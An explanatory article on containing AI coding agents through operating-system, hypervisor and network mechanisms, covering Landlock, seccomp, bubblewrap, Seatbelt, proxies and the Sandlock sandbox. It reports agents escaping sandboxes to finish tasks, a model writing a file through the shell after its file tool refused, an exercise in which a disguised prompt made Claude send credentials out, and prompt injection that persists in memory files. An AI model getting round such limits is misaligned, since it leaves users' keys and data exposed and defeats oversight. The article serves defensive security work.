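# Enforcing limits on AI agents in the operating system, the hypervisor and the hardware

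## Where a limit on an AI agent can be enforced

In an AI agent, a program called the harness runs a language model in a loop. The harness sends the model a user's request and some instructions, and the model returns text. The text is sometimes an answer, but often it is a tool call, a structured request for the harness to do something such as edit a file or run a shell command. The harness does it, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way on developers' own computers, alongside everything else stored there.

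There are broadly two places to limit such an agent, the model and its surroundings. Instructions in the prompt, or training, can make the model less likely to attempt a forbidden action. A limit in the surroundings makes the action fail whatever text the model produces. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, calls the second approach containment and sorts the possible harm by its source. Users cause some of it through malice or carelessness, for instance by having an agent run a destructive command they do not understand. The model causes some that nobody asked for: Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an environment that restricts a process, and everything it starts, to the access someone has granted) to finish a task. Outside attackers may attack the software around the model in conventional ways, or use prompt injection, which means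 placing text in the agent's input that the model wrongly follows as an instruction. That text can be in a README file in a downloaded repository, for example.

In practice, it can be hard to separate faults caused by the user, the model and an attacker. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher, in an internal exercise, tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prepared prompt. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed that step in 24 of 25 tries. The prompt came from the user, so nothing marked it as hostile. A rule that blocks access to the credentials file, or blocks the outgoing connection, works the same way whichever of the three is at fault.

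### One action, from text to hardware

Suppose a developer opens an agent in a JavaScript project and types "run the tests". The harness combines that request with a description of the available tools, the current folder and some standing instructions to form a prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what Codex does next. It sends the prompt over HTTP to a server that runs the model, and the server returns a small record naming a tool, `shell`, and a command for it, here perhaps `npm test`. The command has not yet run on the developer's machine. The model has only proposed it, and OpenAI itself describes training its models to "propose" shell commands. The model is therefore the earliest enforcement point, meaning a place where something allows or refuses the request, but prompts and training can affect only which commands it proposes.

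The next place to enforce a limit is the harness, an ordinary program that can compare the command with a list, ask the developer for permission, or have a second model judge the request. OpenAI's developer guide *Local shell* tells people who write their own harness to sandbox every command, or filter it through strict lists, before forwarding it to the system shell.

If the command passes, the harness has the operating system start a child process, which starts others. For example, `npm` starts a test runner, which loads the project's test files and the libraries they depend on, and one of the tests may start a database or a browser. The harness receives the printed output, but the command may have run any code in the repository, including code the agent wrote minutes earlier. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a script, written earlier by the agent, that contains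 a `git commit`. A check on tool calls detects the request to run the script but misses the commit. *AgentBouncer* (2026) raises the same objection about malicious scripts whose invocation looks benign. Record-keeping has the same problem, and *Agent-Warden* (2026) observes that the actions of generated scripts and compiled programs may never appear in an application's own trace. Giving these child processes settings to follow provides another enforcement point, though a weak one.

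None of the processes can read a disk or send a packet unaided. Processors run code in at least two modes. In user mode, where ordinary programs run, the hardware blocks any instruction that would control a device directly or change which memory the program can access. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, which lifts that restriction. A program that needs a file makes a system call. It puts the details of its request where the kernel expects them and executes a special instruction, which switches the processor into kernel mode at an entry point the kernel set when the machine started. The kernel checks the request, performs it or returns an error, and hands control back to the program in user mode. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) stresses that on Unix-like systems almost every attempt to read stored data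 goes through a single call, `read`, with memory-mapped files as the exception.

A single test run may make thousands of system calls to open configuration files, write a coverage report or connect to the database, and the kernel can refuse any of them. The kernel enforces file permissions, and on Linux it also enforces limits set with Landlock, which restricts the files a process can access, and seccomp, which restricts the system calls it can make. Administrators can add further checks with eBPF, a Linux facility for running small, verified programs in the kernel when chosen events occur, such as the start of a process or a network connection. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) argues for putting these checks in the kernel because a compromised agent in user mode has a much harder time tampering with them there.

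Below the kernel, the hardware checks each memory access against tables that only the kernel can change, which keeps the test runner out of memory belonging to the kernel or other processes. If the agent runs in a virtual machine, a hypervisor controls what that machine's kernel can reach. After a packet leaves the computer, a firewall or relay elsewhere can still drop it.

### Whose rights the test run has

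The kernel decides most requests by checking the identity attached to the process, which on Linux consists of numeric user and group IDs. A child process inherits copies of its parent's IDs, according to Arch Linux's manual pages. When the child starts a different program, its real user ID and supplementary groups stay the same. So the harness, the shell it starts, `npm`, and any program a library starts during installation all run under the developer's identity. Unless someone has arranged otherwise, a test can read the developer's private keys and connect to any host on the internet, because the developer can.

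In the Linux kernel's documentation, Salaün (2026, *Landlock*) calls such global access to files or to the network "ambient rights". These rights made sense when the main concern was protecting a machine's users from one another and a program acted for whoever had started it, but they fit agents badly. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that by default Codex can do everything its user can do. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, found that under each of three command-line agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, including API keys.

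Inheritance also makes limits practical. If the harness starts the first child process with reduced permissions, every descendant inherits the reduction, so nobody has to foresee which programs the test runner will call. Wiesen says the constraints in Codex's sandbox pass down the process tree in this way.

Li and colleagues tested what happens when a limit applies to only one tool. They first replaced the model with a script of fixed tool calls, to see what each harness blocked regardless of the model's behavior. Gemini CLI's file-writing tool refused to write outside the project folder, even in the mode that skips permission prompts, but a shell command reached the same path. They then ran the task five times with a real model. In all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused the write. Five runs are too few to estimate how often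 this happens in general, but they show that it can happen without an attacker. The model was completing the task it had been given, and the check did not cover the process that wrote the file.

### What "below the application" means

A limit lies below the application when the restricted program can neither skip nor change it. This is the case when every route to the protected resource passes through the check, and the check's code, its rules and any records it relies on are all out of the program's reach. A limit that works only if the restricted program complies with it is advisory. Whether a limit lies below the application depends on which program it restricts. A rule in a virtual machine's kernel lies below a test runner inside that machine, but not below an intruder who has taken over that kernel. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the isolation mechanisms of its desktop product Claude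 Cowork by where they run. Of the six main ones, two run outside the guest kernel and would still work if an agent gained full control inside the machine.

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to be able to write their own programs on shared computers, and it commissioned a study of what that would take. The study, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), proposed a reference monitor. Every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device goes through the monitor, which checks it against a list of what the user is authorised to do. The list can be pictured as a matrix with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and entries such as "read" or "execute" in the cells.

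Anderson set three requirements for any real mechanism that does this job, and gave a reason for each.

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that its subjects can alter validates nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs runs with the check suspended, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

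He then applied them to a computer of the day, the Honeywell 635 running the GCOS III operating system, and it did not meet them. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But to read or write data, the program had to call on the supervisor, as the kernel was then called, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if the supervisor itself counted as the monitor, it was too big, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and several exercises had already broken into it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, traced the trouble to hardware with only two states. Supervisor code that needed a little extra privilege had to be given all of it, so operating systems grew into large, totally privileged programs.

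The first two of Anderson's requirements are the definition given above. The third concerns how much confidence the limit deserves, which depends on its trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the limit to hold. For a file rule in the Linux kernel, this base is the processor, the kernel and the privileged program that loaded the rule. Zheng and colleagues list only two items for ActPlane, their system for enforcing agent policies with eBPF: the enforcement engine in the kernel, and the rules that a privileged process loads before the agent starts. Bugs in the compiler that agents use to write extra rules can weaken only those extra rules. But Zheng and colleagues also treat compromise of the kernel as out of scope, so in effect they trust the whole kernel.

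A modern general-purpose kernel fails Anderson's third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to prove correct, since it is far larger than the system he rejected for its size. Li and colleagues nevertheless rate sandboxes on the host as fully meeting all three requirements. Their table counts a defence as verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance, which is a weaker requirement than Anderson's. Rules written in a prompt fail all three in their audit, and this is hard to dispute. The model may not follow the rules, the rules are in the same input as the text they are meant to control, and their effect depends on a neural network that nobody can inspect.

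### Four hard cases

Many products place a filter in the harness's own process. Claude Code, for example, lets users install hooks, small programs that the harness runs before each tool call and that can veto it. Such a filter works well against the model, because the model can act only through tool calls, every tool call passes through the harness, and text alone does not rewrite the harness's code. Li and colleagues accordingly rate hooks as non-bypassable and tamper-proof, but only for the path a check covers. The filter cannot control what a command such as the test runner does once it is running, because the command makes its system calls directly to the kernel. The test runner may also be able to edit the filter's settings. In the mode without permission prompts, all three agents in the experiments could write to their own configuration files, though the researchers did not test whether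 the agents then adopted the changes.

A proxy, a program that relays network traffic and can refuse some of it, can be a proper reference monitor for the test runner even though it is an ordinary program in user mode. The kernel or the hypervisor must block every other route out of the sandbox, and the proxy must run where the agent's processes cannot touch it, so that the test runner can neither go around the proxy nor alter it. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) applies this design to cloud infrastructure: a broker program carries out every change, and all the interfaces that could make a change accept only the broker's credentials. *Kairos* (2026) similarly claims full coverage for its monitor because the isolation around the agent leaves no other channel open. A monitor is therefore "below" a program if the program cannot bypass or alter it, largely regardless of which processor mode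 the monitor runs in. Relying on a proxy does enlarge the trusted computing base, which must now include it. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor (a sandbox for containers) in its products have been dependable, and that the part that failed was the proxy it had written itself.

A limit is advisory if it relies on programs to follow a convention and doesn't block the routes around it. An environment variable is a named piece of text that a process receives when it starts and passes on to any processes it starts. By convention, some of these variables hold the address of a proxy to use for web traffic. Wiesen's first Windows sandbox for Codex had to work without administrator rights, which ruled out the Windows firewall, so the team set the proxy variables to a dead address. Programs that followed the convention lost their connection, which stopped much of the normal traffic.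 Wiesen still called the protection "only advisory". Hostile code could ignore the variables, and so would many harmless programs that did their own networking.

A firewall rule for the harness's program file would have missed the commands that the harness starts, and a rule for Python would have blocked network access for every Python program on the machine. The team therefore accepted that it needed administrator rights, had the installer create a separate Windows user, and ran the agent's commands as that user. A firewall rule now blocks all outgoing traffic from that user. This limit is stronger than the environment variables, which programs could ignore, because the kernel assigns the user that each process runs as.

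The last case covers several recent designs that are called operating systems for agents. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, describe a layer that schedules goals and mediates tool calls, much as a classical operating system schedules threads and mediates system calls. The layer needs no changes to the kernel and can consist entirely of user-mode services. In their follow-up, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), they state that Linux and Windows remain outside the system's boundary and that a small version may fit in one process. If such a layer starts its tools as normal child processes with the user's rights, it is a filter in the harness, despite its name. If it starts them in a sandbox, the underlying kernel enforces the limit, and Sharma and Shah name seccomp and cgroups (Linux's way of limiting a group of processes' memory and processor time) for this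 purpose.

*AgentKernel* (2026) presents a mandatory boundary around the agent that every interaction must cross. Whether a given installation has such a boundary depends on what stops the agent's processes from using the ordinary kernel directly. One way to check is to count the paths from agent to system and see how many are mediated. *Governed MCP* (2026) originally reported that Anima OS mediated all 123 such paths. Its author later rebuilt the test, found 59 paths of which 43 were mediated, disclosed six ungated ones among the system calls, and withdrew the earlier figure. Few others have published such a count.

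### Commands, harness and model server

"The agent runs in a sandbox" can mean that the sandbox contains the commands the agent runs (such as `npm test` and its descendant processes), the harness, or the server that runs the model, which is usually in somebody else's data centre. A limit on one of these does not apply to the others.

Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers the built-in shell tool. Tools from outside servers, which users connect through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol, must enforce their own restrictions. A developer could easily overlook that the harness needs network access to reach the model, even when shell commands have none.

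Anthropic has run the agent harness both inside and outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injected prompt or a tired click on "approve" can get a command run unconfined. In the first version of Claude Cowork, the whole loop ran inside a virtual machine, and no component outside had the authority to grant an exception. But when the virtual machine failed to start, the agent could not even respond to the user, so Anthropic moved the loop out and left code execution inside. It judged the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the files and network connections available to anything the agent executes. However, the harness now runs on the host, so the virtual machine can no longer limit the damage from a flaw in the harness.

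Limits on the model's server mainly protect the model's weights and other customers' data, and they do not protect the developer's files. A cap on the laptop's processor time slows the test suite but does not restrict how much text the model generates.

### Working memory and stored notes

The word "memory" also causes confusion. In operating systems it means RAM, which a process uses while it runs. The kernel allocates RAM, keeps each process to its own share and reclaims it when the process ends. People who build agents often use "memory" to mean notes that last from one session to the next, such as files of instructions and preferences, saved conversations and summaries of earlier work. The kernel handles these like any other files. The model's context, the text it reads on a given call, is different from both. The harness assembles it from such files and the current conversation.

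Ending an agent's process clears its RAM but not the notes it saved to files. Li and colleagues had agents write text into their memory files and found that it reappeared in the model's input at the next session under all three harnesses. Deleting the memory file did not remove the text, because the saved transcript held a copy. A successful prompt injection can therefore outlast the process it arrived in, and Anthropic lists this persistence among the growing risks. A kernel limit on RAM does not affect this persistence, but a file rule can if it makes the notes and transcripts read-only for the commands that the agent runs. The harness would still need write access to them.

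## Limits on files and system calls

By default, the test run can read the developer's private keys, because both belong to the same user. Linux has four main ways to remove that access: file permissions, namespaces, Landlock and seccomp. *The Linux Sandbox*, a guide to the sandbox in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome, lists namespaces, Landlock and two forms of seccomp among the available mechanisms. Chromium chooses among them according to what the running kernel supports. Sandboxes for agents also usually combine several mechanisms, because each checks different information and misses requests that another would block.

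### File permissions, namespaces and bubblewrap

Every file on Linux has an owner, a group and a set of permission bits. When a process tries to open the file, the kernel checks these against the process's user and group IDs. If the `ssh` program can read a private key, the test runner can therefore read it too when run by the same user. Running the agent under its own account would solve this, and Codex does so on Windows, but only an administrator can create the account.

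Namespaces can limit access to files without a second account. A namespace gives a group of processes a private version of something that all processes normally share. In a mount namespace, this is the table of mounts, which determines what files appear at each path. The program that launches the agent's commands can therefore mount the whole disk read-only, then mount the project folder on top of itself as writable, without copying any files. The test runner finds everything at its usual path, but any write outside the project fails with the error "Read-only file system", even where the permission bits would allow it. The launcher can also hide the user's private keys by mounting an empty folder over `~/.ssh`, where they are usually kept.

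Rearranging mounts normally requires administrator rights, but a process without them can do it inside a user namespace, which has its own user IDs and privileges. Salaün explains that a process needs no special privilege to create one. The process then holds every administrator privilege within that namespace, including those needed to create a mount namespace, but gains none outside it.

Bubblewrap is a small command-line program that sets all this up. It creates the namespaces, sets up the mounts in the order the caller asks for, and starts a command inside. It can also add a PID namespace, which hides the machine's other processes, and a network namespace, which starts with no connection.

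The dependence on user namespaces causes trouble on some machines. Privileges inside a user namespace let ordinary programs reach kernel code otherwise open only to administrators, which makes flaws in that code more dangerous. Ubuntu restricts user namespaces through AppArmor, which enforces rules across the whole system. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a developer on Ubuntu 24.04 may have to load an extra AppArmor profile before Codex can use bubblewrap, while on 25.04 installing the package should be enough. Anthropic explains that bubblewrap also has a problem in unprivileged containers, where it cannot mount a fresh `/proc`, the folder through which the kernel publishes information about processes. Claude Code can reuse the container's own `/proc`, but its commands can then see process information that a fresh one would hide.

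### Landlock's path rules

Landlock, which was added in Linux 5.13, restricts access to files without rearranging mounts or creating namespaces. An ordinary process uses it to restrict itself in four steps.

1. It creates a ruleset that names the kinds of action it wants to control, such as reading, writing or deleting files. The kernel will refuse every action on this list unless a rule allows it, and will leave nearly all unlisted actions alone.
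2. It adds rules. Each one ties a folder to the actions allowed on everything beneath it.
3. It sets a flag called `no_new_privs`, which prevents it from gaining privileges by starting a program such as `sudo`.
4. It applies the ruleset to itself, and then usually starts another program.

From then on the process can tighten the restrictions but never lift them, and every process it starts inherits them.

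A process that inherits one ruleset and applies another has two layers, and the kernel permits up to 16. A layer grants access to a file if any of its rules for that file or a directory above it grants that access. The kernel allows the access only if every layer and the ordinary file permissions grant it. Rules within a layer can only add access, so if one rule makes the project writable, no other rule in that layer can make the `.git` folder inside it read-only. A further layer could do so only by listing everything in the project except `.git` as writable, and it would then block new files at the project's top level.

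The first version of Landlock left many operations uncontrolled. Salaün's documentation from October 2026 covers twelve versions.

| Version | What a process can newly restrict or do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Read, write, execute, create and delete files |
| 2 | Control moves and links between folders, which version 1 always refused |
| 3 | Restrict truncation (cutting a file short) |
| 4 | Restrict TCP connections by port |
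| 5 | Restrict control commands to devices |
| 6 | Restrict signals to outside processes, and connections to local sockets without a file path |
| 7 | Control which refusals the kernel logs |
| 8 | Apply a ruleset to all of its threads at once |
| 9 | Restrict connections to local sockets that have a file path |
| 10 | Restrict UDP traffic by port |
| 11 | Set `no_new_privs` in the same step as the ruleset |
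| 12 | Restrict administrator privileges and the use of new namespaces |

Before version 3, a process with no right to write to a file could still empty it. Version 12 still cannot restrict several operations, including `stat`, which reports a file's size and dates, and `chmod`, which changes its permission bits. The test runner could therefore use `stat` to learn that a private key exists, even though it cannot read the key.

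The kernel checks the read and write rules only when a process opens a file, not at each later read. A process can therefore still read files that were already open when it restricted itself, and files that an unrestricted process opens and passes to it. A harness has to close any sensitive files before it starts a command.

A Landlock rule on a folder still applies if someone makes the same folder appear at a second path. But containers commonly use overlay filesystems, which merge several folders into one view. Rules on the original folders do not carry over to the merged view, which needs its own rules.

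Salaün recommends a best-effort approach for older kernels, in which a program checks the kernel's Landlock version and drops any rules that version doesn't support. This keeps software working and gives most users some protection, but the same agent with the same settings can have weaker limits on an older kernel.

### Seccomp and the text behind a pointer

A seccomp filter is a small program that the kernel runs at the start of each system call. It can examine the call's number and up to six arguments, which the calling process has put in the processor's registers. Depending on those values, the filter can let the call go ahead, make it fail with an error, or kill the process. Child processes inherit the filter and cannot remove it.

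This works well when the arguments are plain numbers. To use the network, a program first calls `socket` with a number for the type of address, so a filter can allow sockets for communication within the machine and refuse those for the internet. It works less well for opening files, because the path argument of the `openat` call is a pointer, which is the memory address where the path's text begins. The filter receives the address but cannot read the text. It can refuse all `openat` calls, or only those that open files for writing, but it cannot single out `~/.ssh`. The same problem can affect a call's options. The call `clone`, which starts a process, takes its options as a plain number, but the newer `clone3` takes a pointer to a structure that contains them.

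Even if the filter could read the path, a process could get around it by changing the path after the check. Suppose the filter follows the pointer, finds the path of a harmless project file and approves the call. Before the kernel follows the same pointer to open the file, another thread of the process can change the path, because threads share memory. The kernel then opens a file that the filter never checked. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. It can arise whenever the check and the action read the same changeable data separately.

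Landlock's path rules avoid the race because Landlock checks access inside the kernel, after the kernel has copied the path into its own memory and found the file. The check therefore applies to the file the kernel is about to open, and later changes to the original path text have no effect.

Linux's seccomp user notification makes it possible to check the data a pointer refers to. The filter pauses a call and passes it to a supervisor, a separate process that can read the caller's memory. The supervisor either returns its own result or tells the kernel to continue with the call. If the kernel continues, it reads the arguments again, so a race is still possible because they may have changed since the supervisor checked them. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy". Continuing is safe only if some other limit would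 stop the call should its arguments change.

The mechanism's designers intended the supervisor to perform the operation on the caller's behalf. But the caller may exit while the supervisor is working, and the kernel may give the caller's ID to an unrelated process. A signal may also interrupt the call, and the caller may then reuse the memory that held the arguments. The supervisor must therefore confirm, after reading the arguments and before acting on them, that the caller is still waiting on the same call.

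### Seatbelt on macOS

On macOS, a single mechanism, Seatbelt, enforces most of these limits. A launcher writes a profile, a list of rules about files, network connections and other operations. It passes the profile and the command to run to the built-in program `sandbox-exec`, and the kernel enforces the profile on that command and its descendant processes. Profiles can deny as well as allow, so a profile can make the project writable but keep the `.git` folder inside it read-only, without any mounts.

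Seatbelt can also block Apple Events, the messages through which one macOS application controls another. Without this block, a restricted process could evade its limits by having an unrestricted one act for it. Claude Code blocks Apple Events by default. Anthropic warns that allowing them removes the sandbox's protection against running code outside it, because a sandboxed command can then launch other applications unsandboxed.

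### One policy and three refusals

Suppose the developer's project is in `~/shop` and the private keys are in `~/.ssh`. The agent may read the project and write only there, and it must never read the keys. Its commands also need to read and execute programs in system folders such as `/usr`. On Linux, a launcher could apply the rules in this order:

1. Create new user and mount namespaces, and mount the whole disk read-only.
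2. Mount `~/shop` again as writable.
3. Mount `~/shop/.git` again as read-only. Git keeps hooks there, scripts that it runs automatically at moments such as a commit, and the developer might later trigger one outside the sandbox.
4. Set `no_new_privs` and apply a Landlock ruleset. It allows reading and executing under the system folders, and reading, writing and executing under `~/shop`. No rule covers `~/.ssh`.
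5. Install a seccomp filter that refuses `ptrace`, the call with which debuggers inspect other processes.
6. Start `npm test`.

The mounts come first because a process cannot change mounts once Landlock's file rules apply to it. Narrow mounts come after broad ones so that the narrow ones lie on top.

`npm` now starts the test runner, which starts a helper script from one of the project's libraries. Ordinary file permissions would not stop any of the operations that follow.

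The test runner tries to write a new hook into `~/shop/.git/hooks`. The read-only mount from step 3 blocks the write. Landlock would have allowed it because the folder is inside `~/shop`.

The helper script, a grandchild of `npm`, tries to open a private key in `~/.ssh`. The mounts allow reading anywhere on the disk, but Landlock blocks the attempt because no rule covers that directory. The script inherited the ruleset from the test runner, which had inherited it from `npm`.

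The test runner then tries to read the memory of `ssh-agent`, a program that keeps unlocked keys ready for use. The seccomp filter refuses the `ptrace` call by its number, before the kernel checks which process the call targets. Landlock would have refused the call too, because it lets a restricted process inspect only processes that are at least as restricted.

These rules protect particular locations, so the test runner can still read a key that the developer has copied into a project file or into an environment variable that the harness passes on.

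### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Both products sandbox the shell commands that the agent runs and everything those commands start, although some of their other tools run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's documentation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and OpenAI's *Permissions* give these defaults:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | No | Yes |
| Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback |
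| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Writable | Current folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds | Workspace and temporary folders |
| Readable | Almost the whole disk | Almost the whole disk |
| Read-only inside the project | Agent settings, shell startup files, Git hooks and Git configuration | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |

With these defaults, neither product would enforce the whole policy in the example, because the test runner could still read `~/.ssh`. Anthropic states that Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. The user has to name the files, or block reads of the whole home directory and then allow reads of the project. Codex users can define a permission profile, a feature still in beta. OpenAI gives one that starts from the standard workspace profile, blocks reads of the entire disk, and then allows reads of the few system folders that common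 tools need.

A developer who depends on such a rule should test it. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for Codex users, reports that as of April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer, whatever its configuration. The product changes quickly, so that may no longer be true. The `codex sandbox` command runs any program under the sandbox, so a developer can quickly test the rule by trying to read a harmless file in a forbidden folder.

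Codex on Linux used to rely on Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to block the network, according to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, bubblewrap had become the default, and Landlock remained only for simpler, older-style policies. Policies with read-only or hidden folders inside writable ones stay on bubblewrap so that these exceptions still apply, which fits the fact that Landlock's rules can only add access.

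Much as in the example, the Codex helper program mounts the whole disk read-only, adds the writable folders, and then makes the protected folders inside them read-only again. Where rules overlap, it applies them from the broadest path to the narrowest, so a policy can make `/repo` writable, hide `/repo/a`, and make `/repo/a/b` writable again. The helper also creates user and PID namespaces, sets `no_new_privs` and installs a seccomp filter that restricts network calls. If the policy turns the network off, the helper adds an empty network namespace.

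Mounts apply to particular files, so using them to enforce a rule that describes files by a pattern requires finding the matching files first. One common rule denies access to every file matching `**/*.env`, because projects often keep passwords in files with that ending. On Linux, Codex searches for matches before the sandbox starts, and the user can set how deep it searches. The rule would not cover a matching file below that depth or one that appears after the search.

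A file that does not exist yet is also hard to protect, because a mount needs something to cover. A command that could create a missing settings file might change how the agent behaves the next time the agent starts. Codex mounts `/dev/null`, a special file that is always empty, over the first missing part of the path. Claude Code creates an empty read-only placeholder and removes it after the command finishes. If something kills the session before then, the placeholder remains, and Claude Code later fails to save settings there.

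Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, so even an ordinary commit, which has to write there, needs to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only Git's hooks and configuration file, so the agent can commit on its own but can also damage the project's history. The choice between these approaches depends on whether the developer keeps a copy of the history elsewhere.

Claude Code's optional seccomp filter blocks Unix domain sockets, which processes on the same machine use to communicate. File and network rules do not fully cover these sockets, and a process outside the sandbox may accept requests through them that the sandbox would refuse. Anthropic gives the example of Docker, a program that runs containers, where access to the socket effectively gives access to the whole host.

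The sandbox may also fail to start. If bubblewrap is missing or the platform is unsupported, as native Windows is, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. Codex is stricter and refuses to run a command on macOS if Seatbelt cannot enforce the selected policy. On Linux, it refuses combinations of file rules that the available mechanism does not support. Refusing is the better default for anyone who relies on the sandbox in place of permission prompts.

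### Fixed rules and run-time decisions in Sandlock

Bubblewrap and Landlock both need their rules before the command starts. Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that this suits agents badly, because nobody knows in advance what an agent will run. For example, `npm install` has to use the network and write to the folder for downloaded libraries, but the tests that follow should not be allowed to do either. Their open-source Linux sandbox therefore divides a policy into two parts.

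Sandlock uses the kernel to enforce fixed rules. Landlock restricts which folders can be read or written and limits access to TCP ports, signals and local sockets, while a seccomp filter refuses calls that the policy always forbids. A supervisor handles decisions that depend on what happens during the run, such as where a connection leads, what arguments a new program has, and whether an HTTP request matches the policy. It receives the relevant calls through user notification. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can decide without a race condition, Sandlock refuses the call.

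Although this looks like the use of user notification that the Linux manual rules out, the manual's objection doesn't apply in most cases because Sandlock's supervisor acts on the program's behalf. When a program asks to connect to a server, the supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, duplicates the program's socket and uses the copied address to make the connection itself. The kernel never rereads the address from the program's memory, so changing it afterwards doesn't affect the connection.

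Starting a new program is harder, because the original process has to make that call itself. Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could share the caller's memory before it reads the arguments and lets the call continue. If it cannot freeze them all or keep track of newly created processes, it refuses the call. This is a reasonable way to handle the race, but it depends on the supervisor finding every process that shares the memory. Wang and Zheng point out that Tal Garfinkel catalogued such hazards in 2003 for security tools that intercept system calls.

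Sandlock also uses a program's arguments only as a signal for when to tighten limits, because blocking the download tool `curl` by name would not stop a renamed copy. For example, the application that embeds Sandlock can supply a function that withdraws network access or closes off a folder when the test runner starts. The tighter limits then hold for the rest of the run, whatever the programs are called.

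File changes can be reversible. By default, the supervisor redirects writes to a separate folder. When the program reads a file, it gets the changed version if there is one and the original if not. At the end, the user can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A trial mode shows what a command would change without making the changes. An alternative version, BranchFS, does this in a dedicated filesystem, which avoids going through the supervisor on every file operation. Neither version can undo a network request the program has already sent.

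Sandlock can also chain commands that have different rights. One command might read a private spreadsheet and have no network access, while the next receives its output through a pipe and cannot open the spreadsheet. A hijacked command has only the rights of its own stage. It can still put misleading data into the pipe, and the developer has to divide the task sensibly.

Sandlock needs no administrator rights and, by default, no namespaces, so it avoids Ubuntu's restrictions on them. It needs Linux 6.12 or later because it uses version 6 of Landlock. On an older kernel Sandlock does not run, whereas Salaün's best-effort approach would drop the rules that the kernel doesn't support.

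An agent can start dozens of short commands a minute, so start-up time matters. Wang and Zheng timed the trivial command `echo` on one six-core workstation, taking the median of 20 runs. With Sandlock, the command took about 6 milliseconds, about 5 more than without it. With Docker, it took about 44 times as long as with Sandlock. They also list about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and a similar tool, 100 for Firecracker (which runs very small virtual machines, or microVMs), 200 for gVisor and 300 for a version of Docker that needs no administrator rights. They don't describe measurements for these last four figures, which are best read as rough guides.

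Once a program is running, the slowdown depends on how often the supervisor has to intervene. The database server Redis answered about 75,200 write requests a second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. In a test where the supervisor handled every network message, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. That increase is tiny compared with the time for a call to a language model, which is at least a tenth of a second.

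The security tests are preliminary. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as reading a file outside the allowed folders, connecting to an unlisted server and starting too many processes, and Sandlock behaved as the policy required in all ten. None of the checks tried to win the race or attack the supervisor, so they show that Sandlock applies its rules to ordinary requests but not how well it withstands a determined attacker. Python, Node, `make` and the test tool `pytest` ran without changes once they had access to their temporary folders, but Wang and Zheng leave a wider study of compatibility for later.

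Sandlock's guarantees hold only if the kernel, the supervisor and the program that embeds Sandlock are trustworthy. Its implementation is about 7,000 lines of code, small enough to review, but it depends on the full Linux kernel. Wang and Zheng exclude from their threat model kernel flaws, attackers who already have administrator rights, leaks through side effects such as timing, and deliberate exhaustion of the kernel's resources. Where hostile users share a machine, they recommend a microVM instead.

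## Limits on network access and credentials

The example policy keeps the test runner out of `~/.ssh` but does not restrict its network connections, so the test runner could still send the project's source code, or a password from an environment variable, to any server on the internet. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, an article introducing Claude Code's sandbox, limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other. A hijacked agent with no network limit can send out any file it can read, and one with no file limit can gain network access by altering files that programs outside the sandbox later run.

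The simplest network limit is to allow no connections, which is the default for commands in Codex. But `npm install` has to download libraries, and other commands need to reach documentation or a code host. Most of the difficulty is in allowing some connections while blocking the rest.

### A single channel to a proxy

In the standard design, the sandbox has no network route of its own, and one local channel leads to a proxy outside it. When Claude Code runs `npm install` on Linux, the design works like this:

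1. Claude Code starts the command in an empty network namespace.
2. It leaves one channel open, a Unix domain socket. A proxy that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox listens at the other end.
3. It sets environment variables that tell programs to send their web traffic to the proxy.
4. `npm` reads the variables and asks the proxy for a connection to `registry.npmjs.org`.
5. The proxy compares that name with its lists of allowed and denied domains. If the name is allowed, the proxy makes the connection and relays the data in both directions.

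On macOS, Seatbelt takes the place of the namespace and by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.

Step 3 uses the same kind of environment variable that was only advisory in the first Windows sandbox for Codex. The variables help programs find the proxy. Here, a program that ignores them cannot connect, because the empty namespace leaves it no other route.

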